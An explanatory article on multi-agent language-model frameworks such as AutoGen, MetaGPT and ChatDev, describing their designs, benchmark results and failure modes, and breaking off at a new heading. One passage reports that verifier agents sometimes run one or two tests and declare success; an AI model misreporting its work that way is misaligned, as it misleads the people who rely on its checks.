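# Multi-agent frameworks built on large language models: how AutoGen, MetaGPT and GPTSwarm work and how such systems fail

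## What a team of language-model agents is, and why people build one

A multi-agent system built on large language models consists of two or more programs, called agents, that work on one task and exchange messages or pool their outputs. Each agent runs a language model with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. Since 2023, developers have built such teams to write software, search the web, answer customers and analyse company filings. They often use a framework, which is software for defining the agents, their messages and the order in which they act. AutoGen (2023) organises agents as partners in a conversation, MetaGPT (2023) gives them the job titles and fixed procedure of a software company, and GPTSwarm (2024) treats them as a graph that a program can optimise. Researchers and builders disagree about when a team does better than one agent running the same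 model.

### From a language model to an agent

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The prompt is the text the model receives, and the context window is the most text it can consider at once. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. That is about 2,500 pages at the company's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

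A model alone can describe a web search but needs a tool call to run one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the steps. The developer lists the available operations and the inputs each one takes. The model writes a structured request, such as a search with its search terms. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The program repeats this cycle as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. A model in such a loop, with instructions and a memory of what has happened, is an agent.

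Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent's only memory of its task is the text in its context. In each round, the program sends the model the whole conversation again, including the original task, the earlier replies and the tool results. Two agents can therefore share a base model (the language model that produces their outputs) and still be different agents, because their instructions and conversation histories differ.

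### A definition, and one task in four layouts

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as

*S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω)

where *A* is the set of agents and *E* is the environment they act on, such as web pages, files or a database. *C* is the communication topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Ω is the rule of control, which settles who acts when, how the outputs come together and when the work stops. If *A* has one member, the system is a single agent. At step *t* each agent picks an action from its history, receives an observation, and appends both to the history:

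αₜ = π(*h*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = *E*(αₜ),  *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (αₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here π is the language model's choice and ⊕ means "followed by". Every agent has its own history *h*, so what one agent reads enters another's history only if it arrives in a message or the other agent looks it up. An agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft is still a single agent under this definition, because it does both in one loop.

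The same agents can work under different rules of control. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two. In a handoff, a specialist takes over the conversation and answers the user. In the manager arrangement, one agent calls specialists as if they were tools and remains responsible for the answer.

Suppose a bicycle maker wants a report on the European market for electric bicycles, covering total sales, competitors and regulations. A single agent would research the three subjects in turn, keep all its findings in one context, and write the report from them. Kim and colleagues distinguish four ways to give the job to a team.

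In an **independent** team, three agents each take one subject and have no contact. An aggregator joins their texts, in Kim and colleagues' version without comparing them. If the sales agent counted only the European Union and the competitor agent included Britain and Norway, the market shares will be wrong, and no part of the system can catch the error. Other independent teams give every agent the same question and take a majority vote, which suits a question with one short answer better than a report.

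In a **centralised** team, an orchestrator, which is an agent or program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Here it sends out the three subjects and reads what comes back, so it can detect the mismatch and return the competitor section for correction. But everything has to pass through it, which is why Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck. If the regulations agent finds a coming rule that would ban a competitor's main model, the competitor agent gets that information only if the orchestrator identifies the connection.

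A **decentralised** team has no orchestrator, and every agent can write to every other. Each agent drafts its section, reads the other two and revises, for a set number of rounds or until they all agree. An agent that knows about the rule can now tell the others directly, but an invented growth rate spreads the same way. Once all three sections repeat the invented figure, the report looks consistent, which *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls false consensus.

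In a **hybrid** team, an orchestrator assigns and approves the work, but some agents can also write to each other. For example, the regulations agent sends a warning directly to the competitor agent, and the orchestrator still compares the finished sections.

The layouts also differ in how many model calls they require. The table applies Kim and colleagues' formulas to three agents (*n* = 3) that may each take ten steps (*k* = 10), with two rounds of work (*r* or *d* = 2). The formulas describe how the number of calls grows, so the figures are only a rough guide.

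| Layout | Who can message whom | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | *k* = 10 |
| Independent | each agent to the aggregator | *nk* = 30, plus the joining |
| Centralised | orchestrator and each agent | *rnk* = 60, plus the orchestrator's own |
| Decentralised | every agent and every other | *dnk* = 60, plus the final merging |
| Hybrid | as centralised, plus some direct links | the centralised count, plus direct exchanges |

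Another common layout, not among the four, is the chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next. For example, a researcher's notes go to an analyst, whose findings go to a writer. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) classes MetaGPT as a chain and AutoGen as either a star (its term for a centralised layout) or a mesh (decentralised), depending on how the developer connects the agents.

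### The reasons builders give

The simplest reason to build a team is that some work can be split into independent parts. Sales figures and safety regulations have little to do with each other, so two agents can research them at the same time. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes the benefit as thoroughness. Parallel agents get through more sources, but the team often takes longer than a single agent would because it does so much more computation in total.

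Separate contexts are a less obvious but probably more important advantage. Models recall the contents of their context less accurately as it fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* links this to the architecture, in which every token can relate to every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairs. A helper agent can read tens of thousands of tokens in its own context and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, which keeps the dead ends out of the main agent's context. Larger windows make separate contexts somewhat less necessary, since a million tokens will hold the sources for most market reports, but Anthropic expects irrelevant material to degrade results in windows of any size.

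Builders also want specialised roles. Agents in different roles can have different tools. Anthropic finds that an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and that splitting forty tools among agents for customer records, marketing and messaging reduces these errors. Roles can also differ in their instructions, which might call for a patient support agent or a strict code reviewer. A job title by itself does less, because the base model is the same under every title and the role adds no knowledge that the model lacked. OpenAI therefore advises developers to create a separate specialist only when the next part of the work needs different instructions, tools or policy. A single agent can also manage a large set of tools by searching for them as it needs them instead of loading every description at the start.

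A team can also include a verifier, which is an agent, test or program that checks an output before the team passes it on or accepts it. Anthropic reports that verifiers work well across many kinds of task because they need little background. A verifier can run a test suite without knowing why the code looks as it does, or compare each figure in the market report with its source. Verifiers work badly when the developer leaves the standard vague. A verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve nearly anything, and Anthropic's engineers have seen verifiers run one or two tests and declare success.

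### What the messages leave out

The basic disadvantage of a team is that each agent has to compress what it has learned into messages to the others, whereas a single agent has access to its whole history. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax" and regard it as unavoidable.

Suppose the competitor agent reads 40,000 tokens and reports back in 1,000, leaving out a footnote that says the largest manufacturer's sales figure includes scooters. The footnote hardly matters for a list of competitors, but it matters a great deal for the market total, which another agent is working on. A better summariser would only partly solve this problem, because the sender has to judge what is relevant to work it cannot see.

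A single agent also loses information when its conversation nears the limit of the context window, because the software around the model typically replaces older messages with a summary. But this happens late in the conversation, and the model that writes the summary has the whole task in its context.

How much a team loses depends on how the developer divides the work. Anthropic tried a team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and found that the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. It now recommends dividing work by context, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. MetaGPT instead divides work by job title and relies on standard documents to pass the necessary information from one role to the next.

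A team of agents uses more tokens and messages than a single agent, and this extra use is called coordination overhead. Anthropic estimates that teams use three to ten times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers to start with one agent. Both charge by the token, so this advice runs against their immediate interest, which is some reason to take it seriously.

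### Three terms for what goes wrong

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a chatbot gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's dissertation. In a 2025 paper of the same title, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace the problem to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

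*Error propagation* is the spread of one agent's mistake to others that build on it. A mistake can also weaken as it passes from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that hallucination fell from 0.422 to 0.272 (on a scale from 0 to 1) along chains of three agents, although factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The *joint state* of a team is the state of all its agents and their environment at one moment, including what is in each agent's context and which files exist. No agent sees all of it, so two agents can each act sensibly on what they see and still create a situation that neither has instructions for.

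### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Six of them recur in research on teams:

- **HumanEval**: 164 short Python functions to write from a description, scored by running tests.
- **MBPP** (Mostly Basic Python Problems): about a thousand beginner-level programming tasks, scored the same way.
- **MATH**: 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with one final answer.
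- **MMLU**: multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- **GAIA**: 466 questions for a general assistant that require web searches, files and several steps, each with a short answer.
- **SWE-bench**: real issues from open-source Python projects, which the system must resolve by editing the code so that the project's tests pass.

A model can attempt any task in the first four benchmarks in a single reply. GAIA and SWE-bench require it to act, look at the result and adjust. Kim and colleagues argue that most tests of teams have used single-reply tasks, where making several attempts and taking a vote is enough to raise the score. They argue that these results are a poor guide to how teams perform on long tasks in which each step depends on the last.

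### Five kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, for example that a majority vote corrects errors if the agents err independently, but not whether real agents do err independently. The best way to find out whether any difference in results comes from the team itself is a controlled comparison, in which a team and a single agent get the same tasks, base model, tools and token budget. In many older comparisons the prompts or the budget differed too, and the results of even a careful comparison apply only to the models and tasks tested.

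Researchers study how a failure spreads by planting a known error in one agent's output and following it through the team. This gives good evidence about cause, though a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one a model makes on its own. Other researchers collect traces, the full records of messages, tool calls and results, and label what went wrong in each failed run. Their catalogues show which faults occur in practice, but not whether a single agent would have succeeded where the team failed. Reports from real use cover costs, scale and surprises that no benchmark includes. Most come from companies that sell models or agents, and those companies choose what to publish.

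## AutoGen: agents that work by conversation

AutoGen treats every part of a system as a participant in a chat. The language model, the program that runs code and the person who asked the question all exchange messages through the same few functions, and who replies to whom determines the order of the work. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) call this conversation programming. Their main argument is that models such as GPT-4 can already use feedback in a chat to revise their work, so developers can get agents to cooperate by having them chat with each other.

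### Send, receive, reply

The basic unit of AutoGen is the conversable agent. Each agent has a role and a record of the messages it has sent and received. Its replies can come from a language model, a person, a tool or a combination of these. Its `send` function passes a message to another agent, `receive` takes one in, and `generate_reply` produces a reply.

An automatic reply connects the three functions. When an agent receives a message, it calls `generate_reply` and sends the result back to the sender, unless a termination condition holds. Once the developer starts the conversation, it continues by itself, so a chat between two agents needs no separate module to direct it. The developer can write the termination condition in Python, for example as a maximum number of automatic replies. The default setup also instructs the model to signal the end of the conversation by replying with the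 word TERMINATE when it has completed the task.

AutoGen comes with two ready-made agents. The assistant uses a language model to write text and code. The user proxy, which stands in for the user, asks a person for input or, if none comes, runs any code in the assistant's last message and returns the output. A setting determines whether it always or never asks, and Wu and colleagues advise developers to start with "always" while they look for faults.

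A user proxy that only runs code contains no language model. AutoGen counts the proxy and the assistant as two agents, but by Kim and colleagues' definition they are a single agent with a tool. This difference matters for several of the test results below.

Developers can also write their own reply functions, which let an agent pause its conversation, start another one and reply once the second one ends. In a tutoring example, when a student's assistant gets stuck, it calls a function named `ask_for_expert`. A human expert then works on the question with a second assistant, and only the final message of their conversation goes back to the student's assistant.

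### One exchange, from question to TERMINATE

One of the problems Wu and colleagues used was to simplify √160/√252 × √245/√108. Suppose the assistant writes a program that calls `simplify` from Python's `math` module, which has no such function. (AutoGPT, a single-agent program, made this mistake on the same problem.) The user proxy runs the code and sends back Python's error message, which names the missing function.

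The assistant's context now contains the problem, its own program and the error. Following its default instructions to fix errors and rewrite the code, it produces a new version with `sympy`, a library for symbolic algebra. The proxy runs this version and returns the result, 5√42/27, with an exit code of 0, which means the program finished without an error. The assistant judges the task complete and replies TERMINATE. In the run that Wu and colleagues reproduce, the assistant chose `sympy` on its first attempt.

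The repair works because the error message comes from outside the model. But Python checks only that a program runs, and a program can run without an error and still compute the wrong thing. In one of AutoGen's three attempts at a number theory problem, the code finished normally and its wrong output became the final answer.

English instructions and Python code both control this exchange. The model may not follow the English instructions to fix errors and to write TERMINATE, but the limit on replies and the rule for running code are in Python and always apply. Control can also pass from the model to ordinary code when the model proposes a function call, or from code to a model when a Python function calls the model to make a decision. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models don't follow instructions perfectly, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo, and tell designers to provide other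 mechanisms for cases where the model fails to follow them.

### Group chat

Two agents can take turns replying to each other, but a larger group needs a way to decide who speaks next. AutoGen uses a group chat with a manager that repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's response and broadcasts it to all the others. A language model makes the selection, using a prompt that presents the choice as a role-playing game.

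The manager centrally controls who speaks, but every agent reads every message. Useful warnings and invented figures therefore both reach the whole group, as they do in a decentralised team. The agents also lose the benefit of separate contexts.

Wu and colleagues tried group chat on 12 tasks they wrote themselves. One was to calculate how much someone would have earned by buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest. The group had a user proxy, an engineer that wrote code, a critic that reviewed it and an executor that ran it. They compared this group with the assistant and user proxy pair, and with the same group under a plainer selection prompt that described the task and the roles without the role-play.

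| | Assistant and user proxy | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, plainer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Tasks solved, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Average model calls, GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Average model calls, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Failures to terminate, GPT-4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures to terminate, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With GPT-4, the group solved two more tasks than the pair, while changing only the manager's selection prompt reduced the number solved by three. These results weakly suggest that the prompt mattered at least as much as the additional agents, but on 12 tasks, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

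### What the other tests compare

AutoGen's best-known result is on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Its assistant and user proxy solved 69.48% of the full test set of 5,000 problems, against 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. AutoGen also used GPT-4, but it could run code and read error messages, which GPT-4 alone could not. The result shows what a model gains from running code and correcting its mistakes, but it is little evidence about the value of teams of agents.

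Wu and colleagues also ran a wider comparison on 120 problems of the hardest level, 20 from each of six subjects. AutoGen scored highest. It beat ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, a commercial product in which one model could run code, though the two systems differed in their instructions and software. A Python agent from LangChain, another toolkit, did worse than plain GPT-4, so access to code was not enough by itself to improve on GPT-4. The only real team of language models in the comparison was a debate between an affirmative and a negative side, with a moderator. It had no tools and also did worse than plain GPT-4.

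For questions about documents, the user proxy searches a database and sends the assistant the passages most similar to the question. If they do not contain the answer, the assistant replies UPDATE CONTEXT, and the proxy sends the next batch. Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on 6,775 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of search queries, and about 19.4% of the questions triggered at least one update. Accuracy fell when they told the assistant to say "I don't know" instead. Both versions used the same documents, search method and model, so the comparison isolates the benefit of retrieving more passages. It does not test the benefit of a second agent, because a single agent could do the same. The method also depends on the assistant noticing that the answer is missing. If it answers from an irrelevant passage, the proxy does not send more.

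ALFWorld is a simulated household where a system uses text commands to do tasks such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. An assistant agent chose the actions and an executor agent carried them out. The pair often got stuck, for instance because the assistant found an object and then acted as if it had picked it up. Wu and colleagues listed the common-sense facts the assistant had missed in failed attempts and added a grounding agent to supply them. It did so at the start of each task and whenever the assistant chose the same action three times in a row. On 134 tasks, the average success rate rose from 54% to 69%.

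The versions with and without the grounding agent both used GPT-3.5-turbo, but the developers had written the missing facts into the grounding agent. If the failures they studied came from the same 134 tasks, the 69% overstates the system's performance. Putting the same sentences in the assistant's own context might have worked as well, but they did not try this. ReAct, a single-agent method that alternates reasoning and actions, also reached 54%, though with an older model.

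The comparison that comes closest to a fair test of a team uses OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier could no longer ship to a certain roastery. In the AutoGen version, a commander agent passes the question to a writer agent, which produces code. A safeguard agent checks the code before the commander runs it, and any objection goes back to the writer. Wu and colleagues compared this team with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. They measured how well each identified unsafe code by its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe programs caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Using a separate safeguard raised the F1 score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

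The systems had the same tasks and base models, but their instructions and division of context differed. The safeguard probably does better partly because it judges the code without seeing the history of how it was written. The advantage was much smaller with the stronger model. The test measured how well the systems recognised unsafe code, and a team that does this better may not be better at answering the question.

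AutoGen did worse than RCI, a method that prompts a model to criticise its own output, on 49 small browser tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark. An AutoGen assistant and executor had a success rate of 52.8%, which was 3.6% below RCI. The framework's benefit to programmers is clearer, as it reduced the core code of OptiGuide from more than 430 lines to 100.

### Weaknesses of control by conversation

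AutoGen often relies on a model to end the conversation, and this can go wrong. In the table above, the assistant and user proxy solved 8 of the 12 tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo but failed to end the conversation properly on 9, so on at least five tasks they had the answer and did not stop. In one printed example, the two agents end up repeating themselves. A limit on replies will end such a loop, but it applies whether or not the work is finished. The opposite mistake, stopping too early, is harder to notice because the conversation looks complete. Researchers have since counted both kinds of failure in annotated runs of AG2, AutoGen's offshoot, and Magentic-One, a later team of agents from Microsoft.

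Cost is another problem, because the history grows with every message. If a conversation has *T* messages of *m* tokens each, the author of message *t* has to read the *t* − 1 messages before it. The total reading is

*m* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2

so 20 messages of 500 tokens require 95,000 tokens of reading for 10,000 tokens of writing. In a group chat, the manager also needs the history to choose each speaker, which roughly doubles the reading. Old drafts and failed attempts also stay in everyone's context unless the developer removes them.

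Errors enter the same history. Suppose the engineer in the Apple example writes a share price from memory instead of looking it up. The manager broadcasts the message, and nothing in it distinguishes the guess from a price that a program retrieved. The critic may find the arithmetic correct, and the executor then runs the multiplication and reports success. To catch the mistake, some agent has to question a number that the others have accepted.

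A developer can limit the damage by keeping some conversations private. In AutoGen's chess example, a player proposes each move to a board agent, which checks it against the rules. The opponent never sees this exchange, so illegal moves stay out of its history. When Wu and colleagues removed the board agent and instead told both players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. MetaGPT goes further and replaces much of the chat with structured documents. Wu and colleagues warned that larger systems would need protection against cascading failures and better tools for tracing what the agents had done.

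### What became of the software

The original AutoGen no longer receives new features. It has two successors, one from Microsoft and one from some of the original authors, and both give developers more explicit control over which agent acts when.

Microsoft first redesigned AutoGen in version 0.4, splitting the old group chat into two classes, one where speakers take turns in a fixed order and one where the next speaker is selected (Microsoft, 2025). In October 2025, it introduced Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen's ways of organising agents with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for connecting models to business software (Microsoft, 2025). At the time, VentureBeat quoted Microsoft as promising further bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen. Microsoft's *AutoGen* project page now describes the software as community managed and sends new users to Agent Framework.

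Agent Framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) describes the framework's workflows as graphs in which the developer lays out the steps, branches and parallel parts in advance and the software saves checkpoints. Group chat is still available as one of five patterns.

The other successor, AG2, split from Microsoft's code in November 2024. Its package page lists Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, who co-wrote the AutoGen paper, as administrators. AG2 at first kept the original design, but its developers found that the architecture made new features hard to add. They replaced it in version 1.0, which followed a May 2026 preview of AG2's new network for connecting agents. According to AG2's *Release History*, the old conversable agent and group chat survive as AG2 Classic, which gets only critical and security fixes. In the new design, a developer can define the permitted changes of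 speaker as a transition graph, and the hard limit on the number of turns remains, according to AG2's migration guide.

Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, argue for this kind of change across the field. In their view, adding agents achieves little unless the system also has explicit structures for dividing the work and recording its state. Their survey does not measure how much these structures help.

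Microsoft's engineers have encountered a version of the termination problem in commercial use. *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that opens a ticket just before the application times out. When the application tries again, the chat history shows what the user asked for but not whether the agent did it, so the agent may open a second ticket. An extension to Agent Framework, which Microsoft recently released for general use, therefore stores proof of completion separately from the conversation. The software can then recognise a repeated request even after it trims old messages. The tool still needs its own check for duplicates, because the application could fail after the tool creates the ticket but before the software saves the record.

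## MetaGPT: agents that follow a fixed procedure

In MetaGPT, the developers fix the order of the work in advance, whereas in AutoGen it emerges from a conversation. MetaGPT's agents also hand each other documents instead of chatting. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) wanted to prevent what they call cascading hallucinations, errors that spread when a developer simply feeds one model's output to the next. After several such steps, the parts of a program no longer fit together. Hong and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which a whispered sentence changes as it goes round the room.

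MetaGPT is modelled on human software companies, where standard operating procedures set out who does what, in which order, and what each person has to deliver to the next. Hong and colleagues wrote such a procedure into the prompts of five agents.

### A request on its way through the company

Suppose a user asks for a snake game. The product manager, an agent that can search the web, writes a **product requirements document**. It contains the game's goals, a comparison with competing products, requirements, and user stories such as "As a player, I want to see my score". The architect reads it and produces a **system design**: a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces (each function's name and inputs) and a diagram of which part of the program calls which. The project manager breaks the design into a **task list** with one task per code file. The engineer writes the **code**.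 The QA (quality assurance) engineer then writes **unit tests**, short programs that each check one piece of the code, and uses them to find and fix bugs.

The interfaces best illustrate how structured messages could reduce hallucination. If the architect has specified a function `move` that takes a direction, the engineer can write the file that reads the keyboard without guessing what the snake's file contains. If the architect had only said in a chat that the snake should respond to the arrow keys, the engineer would have to invent a function name in one file and use the same name in the next. A fixed format also makes omissions, such as a missing list of files, easier to notice.

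The agents publish their documents in a shared message pool, and each role subscribes only to the kinds it needs. The architect follows the product manager's documents, for example, and can ignore the QA engineer's. An agent acts only when all the documents its task depends on are in the pool, so the engineer cannot start before there is a design. This rule determines which agent acts next, whereas AutoGen's group chat manager uses a model to choose the next speaker. The rule checks that the documents exist but not whether they are correct.

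In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they missed errors because the reviewing model also hallucinated. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer agent write unit tests and run them. If a test fails, the engineer consults its record of earlier attempts, the requirements document and the design, then corrects the code and tries again, up to three times. As with AutoGen's user proxy, the error message comes from outside the model, but the model still writes the tests, using the same documents it used to write the code.

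### What the procedure adds and what running the code adds

With GPT-4 as its base model, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval problems and 87.7% of MBPP problems at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues compared the HumanEval score with the 67% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Their appendix gives a better baseline from their own runs of GPT-4, which they tested in three ways, five times each.

| System | HumanEval tasks solved |
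|---|---|
| GPT-4, as OpenAI reported | 67% |
| GPT-4, prompt unchanged | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, told to reply only in code | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, with a script that extracts the code from the reply | 81.2% |
| MetaGPT without running code | 81.7% |
| MetaGPT with running code | 85.9% |

Without running code, MetaGPT's simulated company scored half a percentage point higher than a single GPT-4 call with a script to tidy up the reply, a difference of less than one of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Running the code added 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, but a single agent could run tests just as well. However, the procedure had little chance to help on these benchmarks, because a short function hardly needs a system design.

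Hong and colleagues wrote a more suitable benchmark, SoftwareDev, with 70 requests for whole programs. They compared MetaGPT with other systems on only seven of these requests: five simple games, a spreadsheet viewer and a customer database. People rated each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). The main competitor was ChatDev, another simulated software company, in which the agents talk to each other.

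| | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running code | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Corrections by a person | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Running time (seconds) | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens per line | 248.9 | 126.5 | 124.3 |

MetaGPT had nearly all of its lead in executability before it ran any code, which is the best evidence in the paper for the procedure. Running the code mainly reduced the number of corrections people had to make, from 2.25 to 0.83 per program, with each correction covering up to three lines.

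Seven tasks is a small sample, and those tasks may have favored MetaGPT. The version of MetaGPT that does not run its code averaged 3.36 on all 70 tasks, compared with 3.67 on the seven, and ChatDev has no score for the full set. Hong and colleagues also did not test GPT-4 alone on SoftwareDev, so the results do not show whether the procedure beats a single well-prompted model.

The MetaGPT paper presents tokens per line of code as a measure of productivity, but this rewards long programs, even those padded with needless lines. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev and scored better only because its programs were more than three times as long.

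The experiment on roles is weaker. Hong and colleagues tested teams with some agents removed on two tasks. An engineer alone scored 1.0 for executability, and its programs needed ten corrections. Adding a product manager raised the score to 2.0, and adding an architect raised it to 2.5. With a project manager as well, the team scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. The lone engineer's total failure is suspicious, since GPT-4 can write small programs that run. Perhaps the engineer's instructions relied on a design that no other agent was there to provide. A fair comparison would use a single agent instructed to do the whole job.

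### ChatDev's opposite result

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu et al., 2023) also divides development into design, coding and testing, but gives each step to a pair of agents. One gives instructions and the other carries them out, and they talk until they agree or reach ten rounds. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase. To reduce hallucination, the second agent asks for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a software library. Qian and colleagues call this communicative dehallucination. MetaGPT instead tries to prevent vague messages by requiring a set format.

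In Qian and colleagues' own test, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's and 36% of those from GPT-Engineer, a single agent. Human judges preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88% of comparisons. Each system scores well ahead of the other in its own paper.

The base models explain some of this. Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Hong and colleagues found that MetaGPT's executability on five tasks was 3.8 with GPT-4 but 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The measures also differ, because Qian and colleagues counted programs that compile and start, whereas MetaGPT's raters also considered whether a program did what it should. The first measure can overrate unfinished work, because code with missing features may still run, as *Co-Saving* (2025) points out. In that paper's tests, only 37% of ChatDev's programs ran.

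ChatDev also tested its system with parts removed, and these results are more informative than the ranking. Removing the request for details lowered the share of programs that ran from 88% to 84%, and the share free of placeholder code from 56% to 47%. Removing the role descriptions from the prompts lowered the share that ran from 88% to 58%. These descriptions included specific instructions, such as to prefer graphical interfaces or look carefully for bugs. Without them, the programmer wrote command-line programs and the reviewer made only general remarks. The drop is therefore better evidence that specific instructions help than that job titles do.

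### Later tests by other groups

Researchers outside both projects have since tested MetaGPT with newer models, and it has done badly. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 125 detailed specifications from a tourism system and an education system, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 as base models. Three developers rated a sample of 20 on a four-point scale much like the one in the MetaGPT paper. MetaGPT averaged between 2.03 and 2.46, and ChatDev between 2.46 and 2.9. MetaGPT's programs passed only 13% to 20% of the functional tests, even though with DeepSeek it wrote more lines than any other system. This is another reason to distrust tokens per line as a measure.

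*MetaAgent* (2025) scored five software tasks with objective checkpoints instead of human ratings, and MetaGPT averaged 0.35 out of 1. Both *TraceDev* and *MetaAgent* introduce competing systems, so their developers had a reason to want MetaGPT to score poorly.

In *E2EDev*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), who had no competing system, built a benchmark of 46 web applications with 244 requirements. Automated tests check the requirements by clicking and typing as a user would. Across six base models, MetaGPT met 0% to 5% of the requirements. The same models met 22% to 49% when the researchers simply prompted them for the whole program. With Claude Haiku 4.5, MetaGPT also cost six times as much per project as prompting the model directly.

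Scores this close to zero suggest that handovers between the agents failed, and Liu and colleagues' analysis supports this. The engineer often ignored the architect's file structure. Its prompt also had more than ten times as much text about tools as about coding, which probably contributed to the syntax errors. On HumanEval, MetaGPT with GPT-4o solved only about 50% of the tasks, and nearly 30% of its answers did not use the required function name. A working function fails the test if its name is wrong, so part of that poor score reflects instructions that did not reach the engineer. *E2EDev* is also an unfavourable test for MetaGPT, because it consists entirely of web applications and Hong and colleagues had listed user interfaces among the system's weaknesses.

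*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared MetaGPT with four other team designs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. MetaGPT's average accuracy was 34%, against 58% to 80% for the others. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to fixed roles and plans, which cannot adapt to what the agents discover. Their system, LATTE, lets agents add and reassign tasks as they work.

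Their explanation fits the tasks of analysing an unfamiliar dataset and debugging, but not the third task, extending a software library, where the specification listed every function in advance. On that task, a team with an unchangeable task plan scored 40%, the same as LATTE, while MetaGPT scored 6%. MetaGPT's particular roles and handovers are therefore a more likely cause of its low score there than having a fixed plan.

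### A wrong document in good form

A demonstration in the MetaGPT paper shows how a handover can go wrong. The user asks for an app for drawing images, but the product manager's document records a request for a colour meter that shows the red, green and blue values of points on the screen. The rest of the work looks professional but follows this mistake. The document gives goals and user stories for the colour meter and discusses five competing colour pickers. The architect chooses suitable libraries, names the package `color_meter` and, under the heading for anything unclear, writes "The requirement is clear to me." The engineer's code, as printed in the paper, is a colour picker. The QA engineer tests whether it starts with black and accepts white, and a program that cannot draw could pass these tests.

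Hong and colleagues end the demonstration with a picture of a working drawing app, so the printed documents may come from more than one run. The documents still show why later agents would have trouble catching such an error. The format requires a statement of the original request, and the product manager supplied one. The architect mainly follows the requirements document, so it has little reason to check the user's own words. If the engineer's code fails a test, the engineer checks it against the requirements and the design, which both describe a colour meter instead of a drawing app. Running the code can therefore only help the engineer improve the colour meter.

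The subscription system contributes to this problem because, in filtering out irrelevant messages, it can also filter out the one that would expose the mistake. In an AutoGen group chat, every agent has the user's request in its context, but it also has to read everything else. Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their tests, where MetaGPT's product manager repeatedly rewrote or compressed requirements it was instructed to restate.

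The obvious remedy is to keep passing on the original request. Liu and colleagues observed that ChatDev and MapCoder, another team of agents, preserved more details by repeating the requirements in later prompts. *TraceDev* also has a validator that links every requirement to a part of the design and every part of the design to code, then reports missing links to the agents responsible. Programs written with *TraceDev* passed 45% to 57% of Chen and colleagues' functional tests. But an agent first rewrites the user's specification, and the links begin from that rewritten version. A parser checks its grammar and layout but not whether its meaning has changed, so a mistake there could get through, as the colour meter did.

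### What the developers built next

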